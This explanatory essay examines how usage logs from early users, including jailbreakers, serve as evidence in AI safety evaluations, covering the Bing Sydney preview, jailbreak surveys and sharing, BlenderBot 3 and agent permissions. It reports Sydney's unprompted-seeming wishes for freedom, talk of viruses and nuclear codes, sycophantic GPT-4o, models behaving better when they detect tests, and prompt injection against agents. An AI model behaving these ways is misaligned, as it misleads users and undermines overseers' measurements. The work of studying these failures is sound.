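# Early users' boundary-pushing as evidence about AI safety

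## What early users' logs record and what a safety evaluation needs

A company that runs an AI system online usually keeps a usage log, which records what people send the system and what it answers or does. Some users take the system well beyond its intended purpose, and the log keeps their attempts alongside ordinary requests. In a safety evaluation, a developer tests whether a system behaves in harmful or unintended ways, and how often. Developers have mostly done this before release, using questions written for the purpose and people hired to attack the system. Usage logs are another source of evidence, and an early, well-documented case gives a fair idea of what they can supply.

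### The Bing preview of February 2023

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft opened a new version of its search engine Bing, which combined web search with a chatbot running on an OpenAI language model. People had to join a waitlist, and in the launch announcement Microsoft (2023) said it wanted real-world feedback to improve its models as it let more people in. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety work, lists the intended uses as finding and summarising search results, refining a search through chat, and helping with creative writing.

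Within days, users were reporting on Reddit that the chatbot had scolded, lied to or confused them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Users say Microsoft's Bing chatbot gets defensive and testy* (2023). The most famous conversation appears in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), in which a New York Times columnist describes chatting with it for two hours on the evening of 14 February. Roose first asked about its code name and operating instructions. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the psyche that a person hides, and asked the chatbot to answer as that self, as unfiltered as possible. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free and alive. When Roose asked about the most extreme acts such a self might want, it wrote about engineering a deadly virus and obtaining nuclear access codes, and a safety filter apparently deleted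 the message. About an hour in, the chatbot gave its name as Sydney and declared its love for Roose. It kept returning to the subject whatever Roose tried. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave a sensible answer and then resumed its declarations.

Microsoft first explained Bing's behavior in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the opening week. It reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its designed tone. Microsoft suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to mirror the user's tone. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, quoted a more specific explanation from Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of Microsoft's web services. Parakhin said that if a user kept writing rude or strange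 statements, the model could mix up who had said what and start predicting the user's next line instead of replying. Microsoft also admitted that it "didn't fully envision" people using the chat for general discovery and social entertainment.

On 17 February, in the next instalment of *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its reply. Users asked for longer chats to return, and on 21 February, in *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft raised the caps to 6 and 60. The company added that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions, and that finding them was the reason for an open preview. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had gone further in an interview with Roose, calling these things "impossible to discover in the lab".

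Scott's version is hard to accept, because earlier testers had already complained. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, traced a post on Microsoft's support forum to 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch. A user in India had pasted in replies from a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney, including the one quoted in the article's title. Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature code-named Sydney, which ran on earlier models, in India in late 2020. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, found another user on the forum who wanted the bot fixed or removed, and a customer service representative who could not tell which product the complaint was about. Parakhin first wrote that there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", but later acknowledged that the team had apparently missed some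 cases. Willison guessed that nobody escalated the thread because it was so incomprehensible.

The thread suggests that a public trial had produced the warning and that the people who could have acted on it never read it. It does not prove that anyone had caught the February system misbehaving, because Mollman could not confirm that the pasted replies were authentic, and the model involved was an older one. A paid tester with enough time and instructions to keep going could also have held a long, hostile conversation. Microsoft's milder wording, that internal testing would not *typically* find such sessions, is therefore more accurate than "impossible".

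### Early adopters, power users and boundary-pushing

An early adopter is someone who starts using a system soon after release or in a preview, so everyone in the Bing preview was one. A power user is someone who uses a system far more than most, whenever they joined. Few people in the preview seem to have been power users. When Microsoft set the caps, it reported that the vast majority found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures are only a rough guide to how much each person used the system, because they count conversations and one person can hold many short ones. An accountant who starts using a chatbot three years after its release and uses it all day is a power user but not an early adopter.

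Boundary-pushing means using a system beyond its intended purpose or limits. It includes harmless uses, such as chatting with a search engine for amusement, and deliberate probing, such as Roose pushing the chatbot to see what it would write. Other early testers tried to make it break its rules. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse, and people try this for fun as well as for the forbidden content. Microsoft also expected some outright misuse, and gave learning about it as one reason for keeping the preview small. How common each motive is must be judged from separate evidence.

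A user's motive often can't be determined from the text. A journalist who asks a chatbot for its darkest wishes and a person with an actual plan to do harm may type the same sentence. If the model should not have answered, it failed in both cases, whatever the motive. But the motive matters a good deal when estimating how much harm the failure is likely to do.

### What a log holds and what it leaves out

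The simplest chatbot log holds the prompts and answers in order, with any ratings that users gave. If the system can use tools, such as a web search, a full log also holds the calls it made and the results. Microsoft explained that Bing's model received the user's prompt together with the recent conversation, standing instructions and the top search results. Someone trying to work out why an answer went wrong would want all of these, since a false statement may have come straight from a bad web page.

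Logs of agents, systems that carry out tasks by acting on files or other software, are longer and harder to read. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions between people and agents, many of them in the coding tool Claude Code. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that a single agent run can depend on hundreds of tool calls, the state of the code at that moment and temporary network faults. Much of this is outside the conversation and has changed by the time anyone reads the log.

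Other information never enters the log. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, collected such gaps for the US standards agency NIST from three workshops and 87 papers. One gap is intent. The makers of Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing usage, concede that it cannot settle what a user meant by a request. Another is the user's identity, and a workshop participant observed that the stakes change if the user is a child or a doctor. Logs also omit consequences, such as what happens after someone follows bad advice about a medicine.

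User ratings do little to fill these gaps. Another participant warned Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, which would make a system look worse than it is. Ratings can also make a system look better than it is. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. The training had included a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) the company concluded that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. A thumbs-up in a log may therefore belong to an answer that a safety evaluation should count as a failure.

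In the logs, a user who left because they got what they needed looks the same as one who gave up in disgust, since both stop typing. Users who complain may do so elsewhere, as the user in India did on a support forum. That forum has since gone offline, but Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, points to an archived copy.

### Discovery and prevalence

Discovery is learning that a kind of failure exists, and prevalence is how often that failure occurs in a stated population of users, conversations or turns. Microsoft made the same distinction in its account of Bing, defining attacks by expert testers as a way to identify potential harms, "distinct from systematic measurement".

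A single log entry can be enough to discover a failure. If the developer's own record shows the chatbot declaring love to a user who is trying to talk about something else, then the system can do that, however many ordinary conversations it also has. The record has to be genuine, which is easier to establish for a log than for a screenshot on a forum, and people have to agree that the behaviour counts as a failure. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that Roose was an unusual user who was deliberately pushing the chatbot.

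Estimating prevalence requires a denominator, and the Bing case shows how easy it is to pick a bad one. Microsoft attributed its caps on session length to "a handful of cases". The relevant denominator is the number of sessions with 15 or more questions held before 17 February, which Microsoft's posts do not include. After a month Mehdi, in *The New Bing and Edge*, counted more than 45 million chats, at roughly three per session, or about 15 million sessions. Dividing the handful by that total gives a failure rate below one in a million, but the handful includes only cases that Microsoft noticed, and the company had already overlooked some in India. The caps also applied from the tenth day, so most of that month's sessions could not have grown long enough to go wrong in this way.

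The failure rate also depends on the unit counted. Suppose a log holds 1,000 conversations, of which 990 last 5 turns and 10 last 50 turns, and the model fails exactly once in each long conversation and never in the short ones. It then fails in 1 percent of all conversations, about 0.18 percent of turns (10 out of 5,450), and 100 percent of long conversations. All three figures are correct, but a reader given only one, without the population it describes, could be either alarmed or reassured.

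Even a common statistic can omit the population it describes. Microsoft announced after a week that 71 percent of users had given the AI answers a thumbs-up, but did not say how many users had rated any answers. Anthropic, by contrast, specified that its study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The study is about how people work with the tool rather than safety, but a failure rate would need the same details about its sample.

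A rate can also have an exact denominator and still describe the wrong population. To measure harmful content in Bing, Microsoft had experts write templates for conversations that might lead to it. A second program then played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the resulting conversations under guidelines adapted from those of human labellers. Running this test on each new version of Bing gives a good comparison between versions. It gives a weak estimate of how often real users meet harmful content, because every test conversation starts from a template that experts thought might produce it.

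A system may still be capable of a failure that does not appear in its logs. If a failure occurs independently in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sample of a million conversations has just under a 10 percent chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### Logs beside written tests and hired testers

The older methods are the written test, which uses a fixed set of prompts and rules for scoring the answers, and red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to make it misbehave. Logs are clearly more realistic than written tests. OpenAI used its model GPT-5.2 to classify material as real use or as a test. It labelled about 5 percent of real traffic as test-like, but nearly all of the material in traditional test sets made up mostly of artificial examples. A model that recognises a test may behave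 better during it than it would with a customer.

Logs and written tests are more evenly matched on coverage. A written test covers only what its author thought of. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of truth or good sense. Its existing tests looked fine, and the small number of users who tried the model liked it. Some in-house expert testers came nearest to catching the problem when they felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company relied on the test and trial results instead. This is some evidence against logs as well as written tests, because part of the false reassurance came from real users. Ordinary users also seldom ask for the most dangerous things. OpenAI does not expect its log-based method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it still uses red-teaming for rare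 and severe risks.

Cost depends on what a developer already has. Written tests require new labour for each new kind of failure, whereas, according to OpenAI, a pipeline that draws on logs needs a large initial investment and much less afterwards. Collecting the conversations costs the developer little, but participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues said that comprehensive monitoring is expensive, especially with human reviewers, and that some organisations avoid it for that reason.

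The most serious objection to logs is that they record a failure only after someone has met it. OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic update on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. The full rollback began on Monday and took about a day, and people were getting advice from the model throughout. A small preview exposes fewer people, and the remaining risk may be acceptable for a chatbot that turns rude or lovesick. It is much less acceptable for an agent that can delete a firm's records, because the first failure logged may already be a disaster. Developers can partly address the objection by testing a new model on stored prompts from an older one before release, which may reveal a failure before any customer meets it. This requires prompts from earlier users, which a system that is the first of its kind doesn't have.

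## Who pushes the boundaries of AI systems, and why

Testing a new model on stored prompts can only reveal failures triggered by something an earlier user typed. The value of a log therefore depends on who used the system and what they were trying to do. Early adopters seem the most likely to push boundaries, because people who seek out a new system tend to be curious and nobody yet knows its limits. The Bing preview is consistent with this assumption but doesn't provide a test of it, because it had no later users for comparison.

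### Regular users in a national survey

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, compared a wider range of users. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, who closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 1,166 used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least once a week. Dropping incomplete and careless responses left 906 regular users. Grosse and Ebert asked them whether a chatbot had ever deliberately refused them something and, if so, whether they had ever tried to get it anyway. Of the roughly 834 people who answered the question about refusals, 231 (28 percent) had tried, about half of them once and half several times.

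More than half of those 834 had never been refused, so they had nothing to get around. Of those who had, about two thirds tried to get past the refusal. A stricter chatbot might therefore lead more of the same people to try jailbreaking. The definition of jailbreaking is also broad. It covers anyone who pressed on after a refusal, including a participant who believed the chatbot had misunderstood ("I was doing nothing wrong"), so the 28 percent is not the share of users who mount clever attacks.

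Very recent and very long-standing users had tried jailbreaking more often than the people in between, and the difference was larger than chance would easily explain. But when Grosse and Ebert included length of use in a regression with age, gender, education, skill with technology and other traits, none of them predicted who had tried it. This was true even of gender, although roughly a third of the men in the sample had tried jailbreaking and only a sixth of the women. They concluded that they could not confirm earlier findings that linked jailbreaking to early use.

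This weakens the assumption about early adopters but doesn't refute it. The earliest answer respondents could choose for when they first used a chatbot was "more than one year ago". ChatGPT had been out for about 19 months by then, so this answer grouped people who signed up in its first week with people who joined half a year later, when it had well over 100 million users. A regression that tests for a steady rise or fall with length of use can also miss a pattern in which boundary-pushing is high among both the newest and the longest-term users.

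The high rate among recent users is the more interesting part of that pattern because the question asked whether people had *ever* tried, which gave long-standing users more time to have done so. Some newcomers had still caught up with them. Perhaps people test a chatbot's limits when it is new to them, even if it has been available for a long time. If so, boundary-pushing will continue as long as new users keep arriving, and a developer who studies only the logs of a preview will miss much of it.

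### Curiosity, fun and other motives

When Grosse and Ebert asked the 231 people for their reasons, 129 said they were exploring what the chatbot could do or where its limits lay, 121 wanted entertainment, and 120 wanted the information it had withheld. The total exceeds 231 because 103 people gave two or three reasons. The survey did not list causing harm as a possible answer. Someone who wanted instructions for a crime would presumably have ticked the option for information, or lied, so the survey does not measure how common malice is.

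In *Summon a demon and bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2025) studied the most committed boundary-pushers. In December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, they interviewed 28 people who were deliberately trying to make language models misbehave. They began with the most active participants in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

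Most of these early users tested AI systems' limits in their own time, mainly from curiosity and for fun. One described wondering whether a model would do a particular thing and getting "trapped for an hour or two" trying to make it do so. Many were also worried about the technology, and one wanted people to see that the safeguards would "break down immediately" against a clever opponent. A few already did this work professionally, one hoped to be hired for it, and another enjoyed having a post seen by 100,000 people.

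None of the interviewees expressed a wish to do harm. This is weak evidence about boundary-pushers in general, because Inie and colleagues recruited people who discussed their attempts openly, and someone planning a fraud has good reason to keep quiet. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would confess to a crime. They also chose not to report how many participants had each motive, because they wanted to map the range of motives, not measure how common each one was.

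Most of the interviewees kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's answers, and one described their notes as "a jumbled mess". They posted only a selection online, probably weighted towards the funniest and most alarming results. The developer's log also includes the attempts that the model handled well, and without them it is hard to judge how difficult a failure was to produce.

Some of what these users found would also matter to people who never push boundaries. One interviewee tested a counselling chatbot by describing their own problems, "nothing crazy", and it suggested suicide. A vulnerable user could have received the same answer. Inie and colleagues point out that someone who spends twenty turns trying to get a toxic reply from a model is unlikely to be shocked by it. But they add that a model which reveals sensitive information after twenty turns is still dangerous,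 even if the user was deliberately trying to get it.

### How jailbreaks spread in 2023

Much boundary-pushing is copied. During 2023, people posted jailbreak prompts for others to use. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced who posted these prompts and where. They collected 15,140 prompts, dated between December 2022 and December 2023, from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, and found that 1,405 were jailbreaks.

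The collection covers 7,308 accounts, of which 803 shared at least one jailbreak. Most of these, 632 (79 percent), did so only once. Another 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each, for a total of about 250, somewhat under a fifth of all the jailbreaks collected. The most prolific user shared 36 over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Such a user tries each new model early but already has months of practice, and probably writes very different prompts from a novice who joins the same week.

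Far more people read these prompts than wrote them. A Reddit forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT gained 12,800 members in six months, but Shen and colleagues found prompts from only 183 accounts there. Many of the other members had presumably come to copy prompts. If a thousand of them paste in the same one, the log contains a thousand attempts at one person's idea. The later copies reveal little new unless the model or its safeguards have changed.

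Until August 2023 most of the jailbreaks appeared on Reddit and Discord, and from September about three quarters came from prompt-sharing websites. One family of similar prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking each other to keep such prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. A researcher who followed only Reddit would have missed this family for more than four months, although the developer of the model under attack would have had the prompts in its logs the whole time.

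### The BlenderBot 3 deployment

BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States on a public website in August 2022, provides unusually full early evidence of how much actual conversation is boundary-pushing. Surveys of users and collections of shared prompts cannot show this. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the chatbot's first 15 weeks, all from users who had agreed to share them for research.

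Xu and colleagues divided the conversations using the chatbot's own safety classifier, a program that flags offensive or otherwise unsafe messages. They called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, and standard otherwise. This made 167,509 conversations standard (74 percent) and 60,128 adversarial (26 percent). The adversarial conversations contained 29 percent of all user messages, and Xu and colleagues describe the division as roughly 70/30. The classifier sorted conversations, so one person could have had both kinds, although they present the division as one between participants.

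The researchers call the split "relatively arbitrary". Conversations averaged 23 messages, counting both sides. In a conversation with fewer than 20, a single flagged message is more than 5 percent of the total, so one insult could get a short chat classed as adversarial. But a polite, patient jailbreak might count as standard, as might Roose's courteous questions to Bing about its shadow self.

The classifier also performed poorly on data from the deployment. It scored 51 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines how many unsafe messages a classifier catches with how many of its flags are correct. A version that the researchers retrained on such data scored 98. The comparison is a little unfair to the original, which had already screened the chatbot's replies during the deployment, so any unsafe replies left in the data were ones it had missed. Still, "adversarial" here means something like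 "containing a fair amount of language that an imperfect classifier flagged as unsafe".

The chatbot behaved noticeably differently in the two groups, even though the division was crude. Xu and colleagues paid online crowdworkers to judge about 13,000 messages, with three voting on each. The crowdworkers judged 0.59 percent of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4 percent in adversarial ones. Its replies were also more often nonsensical or off topic in the adversarial group. Part of the gap may come from the method. If flags on the chatbot's own messages counted towards the 5 percent, its bad replies would have helped to classify conversations as adversarial. Users' behaviour differed even more, with 4.8 percent of their messages inappropriate in standard conversations and 23 percent in adversarial ones. A developer looking for new failures would do well to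 start with the adversarial group but also check the standard one.

Everyone who used BlenderBot 3 in these 15 weeks was an early adopter, and about three quarters of their conversations were standard. Most early use was therefore fairly ordinary, at least among people willing to share their chats. The figures aren't broken down by date, so they can't show whether the first users pushed boundaries more than those who came in November.

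Users could also give a reply a thumbs-down and choose a reason. They marked 2,272 replies as inappropriate, but crowdworkers judged 45.8 percent of those to be good. This share was only slightly higher in adversarial conversations (50 percent) than in standard ones (44 percent), so trolling does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. The crowdworkers may also have been wrong in some cases, since users know better what they wanted and why a reply upset them. Xu and colleagues took the frequent disagreement as a sign of how hard it is to judge conversation.

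The flags were still informative, because crowdworkers rated 82.5 percent of replies without any feedback as good. A developer could reasonably use flags to choose which conversations to read first, but would overcount failures if it treated every flag as one. Treating a lack of feedback as approval would also lead it to undercount badly, since crowdworkers found about 1.1 percent of the chatbot's replies inappropriate, roughly ten times the share that users flagged.

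### Early users of agents

The danger of an agent often depends less on what a user types than on what the user allows it to do. OpenClaw is an extreme example. It is an open-source program that lets people run an AI agent on their own computer and instruct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, reports that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built the first version as a weekend project in November 2025 and that it became a sensation at the end of January 2026. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that it had more than 360,000 stars on GitHub by May. Stars measure interest better than use, but they suggest that OpenClaw spread unusually fast for a program that needs account credentials and access to local files, and that can extend itself with software written by strangers.

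Not all of OpenClaw's early users were experts. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw as open to people without technical skills, and notes that users give such assistants broad permissions over very sensitive personal data. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) quotes a user who had been running OpenClaw for a few months and was "increasingly worried about prompt injection", an attack in which the agent follows instructions contained in text it reads, such as an email.

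OpenClaw can't do its intended job without this access, so granting it isn't really boundary-pushing. These early adopters took a large risk while using the product more or less as its maker intended. Much of the evidence of what their agents did is also on the users' own machines, where model developers can't reach it. The company that supplies the model receives the agent's requests, but Anthropic has said that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from its customers' agents into sessions. The logs that developers get from some of the most adventurous early users may therefore be among the least usable.

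Coding agents give a better view of how permissions change over time. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the figure passed 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users had not stopped watching, since they interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. The analysis concerns experience rather than early adoption, because it includes only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and so leaves out people who took up the tool in its first months. Some of the rise may also come from cautious people dropping out before 750 sessions, rather than from users becoming more willing to grant automatic approval.

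The UK survey gives a little more direct evidence on early use. In mid-2024, 24 percent of those who used chatbots at work had given one access to another program, such as their email or calendar. Grosse and Ebert found that the only predictor of this was whether the employer allowed chatbots at all, not how long someone had been using them.

Ignorance of the risks does not seem to explain why users give agents wide permissions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. For requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, 21 percent often did so. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43 percent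 of those who did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The researchers recruited volunteers through social media and a paid survey panel, so these percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Users probably approve some agent actions because they are tired. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A log alone can't show whether someone who approved a risky command was being bold or was just tired.

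Some of the most alarming log entries may come from evaluations rather than ordinary users. When Anthropic had its model Claude score nearly a million agent actions for risk, the riskiest groups included attempts to plant hidden code that steals access keys. The company expects many of these were evaluations, not real attacks. A developer that mistook them for customers' behaviour would overestimate how dangerous its users are.

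## How heavy users distort failure rates, and how to correct for it

A failure rate computed from a log is an average over everyone who used the system, weighted by how much each person used it. If a few people produce much of the traffic and also trigger failures unusually often, the rate will overstate how often an ordinary customer will encounter failures. This is selection bias, an error that arises when the people in a sample differ from those the conclusion is about. A developer can correct part of it with simple arithmetic, but this requires information that is hard to get for a new system.

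### The overall rate as a weighted average

Suppose a developer divides the turns in a log into groups that don't overlap, such as those from power users and those from everyone else. Then

overall rate = sum over groups of (group's share of turns × failure rate in the group).

This holds for any grouping of users, since it is only a way of counting the same failures. It separates how the system behaves with each group from how much each group uses it, whereas a single percentage combines the two.

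In the BlenderBot 3 data, for example, the conversations that Xu and colleagues classed as adversarial contained 799,604 of the chatbot's 2,762,243 replies, or 29 percent. At the crowdworkers' rates of 0.59 percent inappropriate replies in standard conversations and 2.4 percent in adversarial ones, the overall rate is 0.71 × 0.59 + 0.29 × 2.4, or about 1.1 percent. The adversarial conversations contribute roughly 0.69 of those 1.1 percentage points, so 29 percent of the replies account for about 62 percent of the inappropriate ones.

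If the chatbot had then reached a wider public and the adversarial share had fallen to 5 percent, the overall rate would have dropped to 0.95 × 0.59 + 0.05 × 2.4, or about 0.68 percent, without any change in the chatbot. A developer who compared the two logs might well have credited its engineers with the improvement. The developer could just as easily make the opposite mistake. If a new version cut both groups' failure rates by a fifth while the adversarial share rose to half, the overall rate would rise to 1.2 percent even though the model had improved.

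The 5 percent figure is invented. To learn the true share for another product, a developer would have to take the classifier that sorted the BlenderBot conversations and run it on that product's conversations.

### Rates per turn and rates per user

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000 users. Of these, 900 send 10 messages each and get a bad answer 0.1 percent of the time, while 100 power users send 200 messages each and get a bad answer 1 percent of the time. The log holds 29,000 messages and, on average, 209 bad answers, a failure rate of 0.72 percent. The power users are a tenth of the people, but they send 69 percent of the messages and get 96 percent of the bad answers. Averaging the failure rate over users instead gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.19 percent.

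The gap between the two figures has an exact formula. If *m* is the number of turns a user takes and *r* is that user's failure rate, then

rate per turn = average of *r* + (covariance of *m* and *r*) ÷ average of *m*.

The covariance is positive if people who use the system more also have higher failure rates. It is zero if the two are unrelated, so heavy use doesn't distort the failure rate by itself. The covariance would be negative if heavy users learned with practice to phrase their requests so that the system rarely went wrong. A failure rate per turn would then make the system look safer than it is for a typical user.

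Neither figure measures how many people encounter a failure. If failures occur independently, each light user in the example has about a 1 percent chance of encountering at least one, and each power user has an 87 percent chance, so about 96 of the 1,000 users would be affected. That number probably matters most for failures that do serious harm the first time they happen. The rate per turn is more useful for predicting how many bad answers a system will give at a given volume of traffic.

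### Repeated turns from the same person

A rate can describe the right population and still look more precise than it is. The usual margin of error treats each turn as an independent draw, like a separate toss of a coin. Turns from one person are not independent, because someone who has just tried a jailbreak is likely to try another. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

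Here *m* is the number of turns per user, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two turns from the same user. *ρ* is 0 if one outcome gives no information about the other, and 1 if each user's turns either all fail or all succeed. Dividing the total number of turns by the design effect gives the number of independent turns that would estimate the failure rate equally precisely.

A log of 100,000 turns from 2,000 users has 50 turns per user. If *ρ*, the correlation between turns from the same user, is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the log is as informative as about 17,000 independent turns. For a measured failure rate of 0.5 percent, the 95 percent margin of error grows from 0.04 to 0.11 percentage points.

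Collecting more turns from the same people soon stops helping. As *m* grows, the value of each user's turns approaches that of 1/*ρ* independent turns, which is ten in this example. Uneven use reduces the information further. When users take different numbers of turns, *m* in the formula becomes the sum of their squared turn counts divided by the total number of turns. For the 1,000 users above, this raises *m* from 29, the plain average, to 141. With the same *ρ*, their 29,000 turns carry as much information as about 1,900 independent turns, rather than the 7,600 that the plain average would suggest.

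The value of 0.1 is only an assumption, and real logs vary. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) analysed 202 conversations between language models and four German-speaking users, one of whom supplied 79.1 percent of the turns. Schessl looked for links between measurable features of a turn and signs of manipulation. Of the 65 links that passed a standard test treating turns as independent, 30 failed once the analysis allowed for dependence between turns. In a separate set of counselling dialogues, treating whole recordings as the unit of analysis widened the margins of error by a median factor of 1.7, which corresponds to a design effect of about 3. But the correction changed almost nothing in three other public collections of dialogue. These figures concern correlations, so they don't transfer directly to failure rates.

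A developer can measure the problem in its own log by resampling users. It draws users at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the turns of each one drawn, and recomputes the failure rate. After it does this a few thousand times, the spread of the results gives a reliable margin of error if the log has many users. With four users, one of whom wrote most of the log, the developer couldn't learn much about people in general by any method.

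### Heavy users and late arrivals in real traffic

The examples so far assume that heavy users behave differently from light ones. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) tested this on users of Bing Copilot, the later name of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. They took conversations from January to September 2024 and excluded anyone who appeared in the first three months, so the remaining users were probably new. Because most people used Copilot on only a few days, they sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, and a similar number with 50 or more, to include enough heavy users. The sample contained 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. They used a separate random sample of about 1,000 conversations a day to track how overall use changed.

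People active on 26 days or more wrote more complex messages and had more conversations per day than those active on 10 days or fewer. About 9 percent of their conversations were about programming, compared with 5 percent for the least active group, and a smaller share were about travel or shopping. These differences were already present in the early conversations of people who later became heavy users.

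Individual users changed little over their time with Copilot. The complexity of their messages rose by 6 to 10 percent, and the share of tasks completed rose by no more than 2 percent. Changes in the whole population were about three times as large, and differences between activity groups were about ten times as large. The measure of completed tasks is shaky, since two human annotators agreed on only 62 percent of a test sample, but the same pattern appears in what people used Copilot for. Over six months, simple factual lookups fell from 62 to 49 percent of all conversations, and requests to write or edit text rose from 6 to 12 percent.

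If individuals hardly changed, new arrivals must have driven most of this shift. Hicke and Tomlinson checked this by comparing people who had used Copilot on only one to four days, grouped by when they first used it. Those who joined later differed from those who joined earlier, in line with the overall trend. A developer therefore can't expect the log of a preview to become representative as its users settle down. Giving heavy users less weight doesn't solve the problem either, because late arrivals differ from early ones even among people who barely use the system.

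The one habit that changed noticeably was the number of different kinds of task people tried, which fell by 10 to 30 percent over their time with Copilot. This fits the idea that people explore a system most when it is new to them, but trying more kinds of task isn't the same as pushing a system past its limits, and the study didn't measure jailbreaks or safety failures. Even its earliest users joined more than a year after the Bing preview, so how much a chatbot's first adopters differ from later ones still has to be inferred.

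Hicke and Tomlinson repeated their analysis on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Its users shared their chats in return for free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a website used mainly by machine-learning developers. WildChat conversations resembled those of Copilot's most active users more than those of its least active. On a measure of difference where zero means identical, the purposes of WildChat conversations scored 0.26 against the most active Copilot users and 0.34 against the least active. For subject matter, the scores were 0.19 and 0.28. Even WildChat's least active users devoted 14.5 percent of their conversations to programming, nearly three times the share among Copilot's least active users. The researchers could identify WildChat users only by scrambled internet addresses, which makes WildChat's activity groups unreliable but doesn't affect the comparison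 of the two collections as a whole.

About 39 percent of WildChat consists of prompts that open with the same 500 characters as at least 99 others, which suggests that programs sent many of them. A single template, for a playful character in a game's group chat, accounts for more than 200,000 entries. Hicke and Tomlinson left out everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid the worst of this. A failure rate computed over the full collection would largely measure how the model responded to a few scripts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found WildChat somewhat useful for forecasting failure rates.

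*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared power users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode with a random sample of people who used the same mode, though it examined emotional use and not safety failures. Each day, the researchers added the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in that mode to the power-user group, and they never removed anyone. Automatic classifiers then searched the transcripts for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or the chatbot calling the user by a pet name. Power users set off every classifier more often than controls did, and some, including the one for pet names, more than twice as often.

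Power users varied widely. Phang and colleagues looked more closely at about 6,000 who spoke mostly English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered the classifier in less than 1 percent of their conversations, if at all. Among the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and a few users triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations. An average across power users would obscure this minority almost as much as an average across all users.

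Heavy users of Copilot leaned towards professional work and made less small talk, while heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode had more emotional conversations. Which way heavy users bias a failure rate probably depends on the product and on the failure the developer is counting.

### Reweighting a log

If a developer knows which mix of users a rate ought to describe, it can give each turn a weight:

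weight = group's share of turns in the target population ÷ group's share of turns in the sample.

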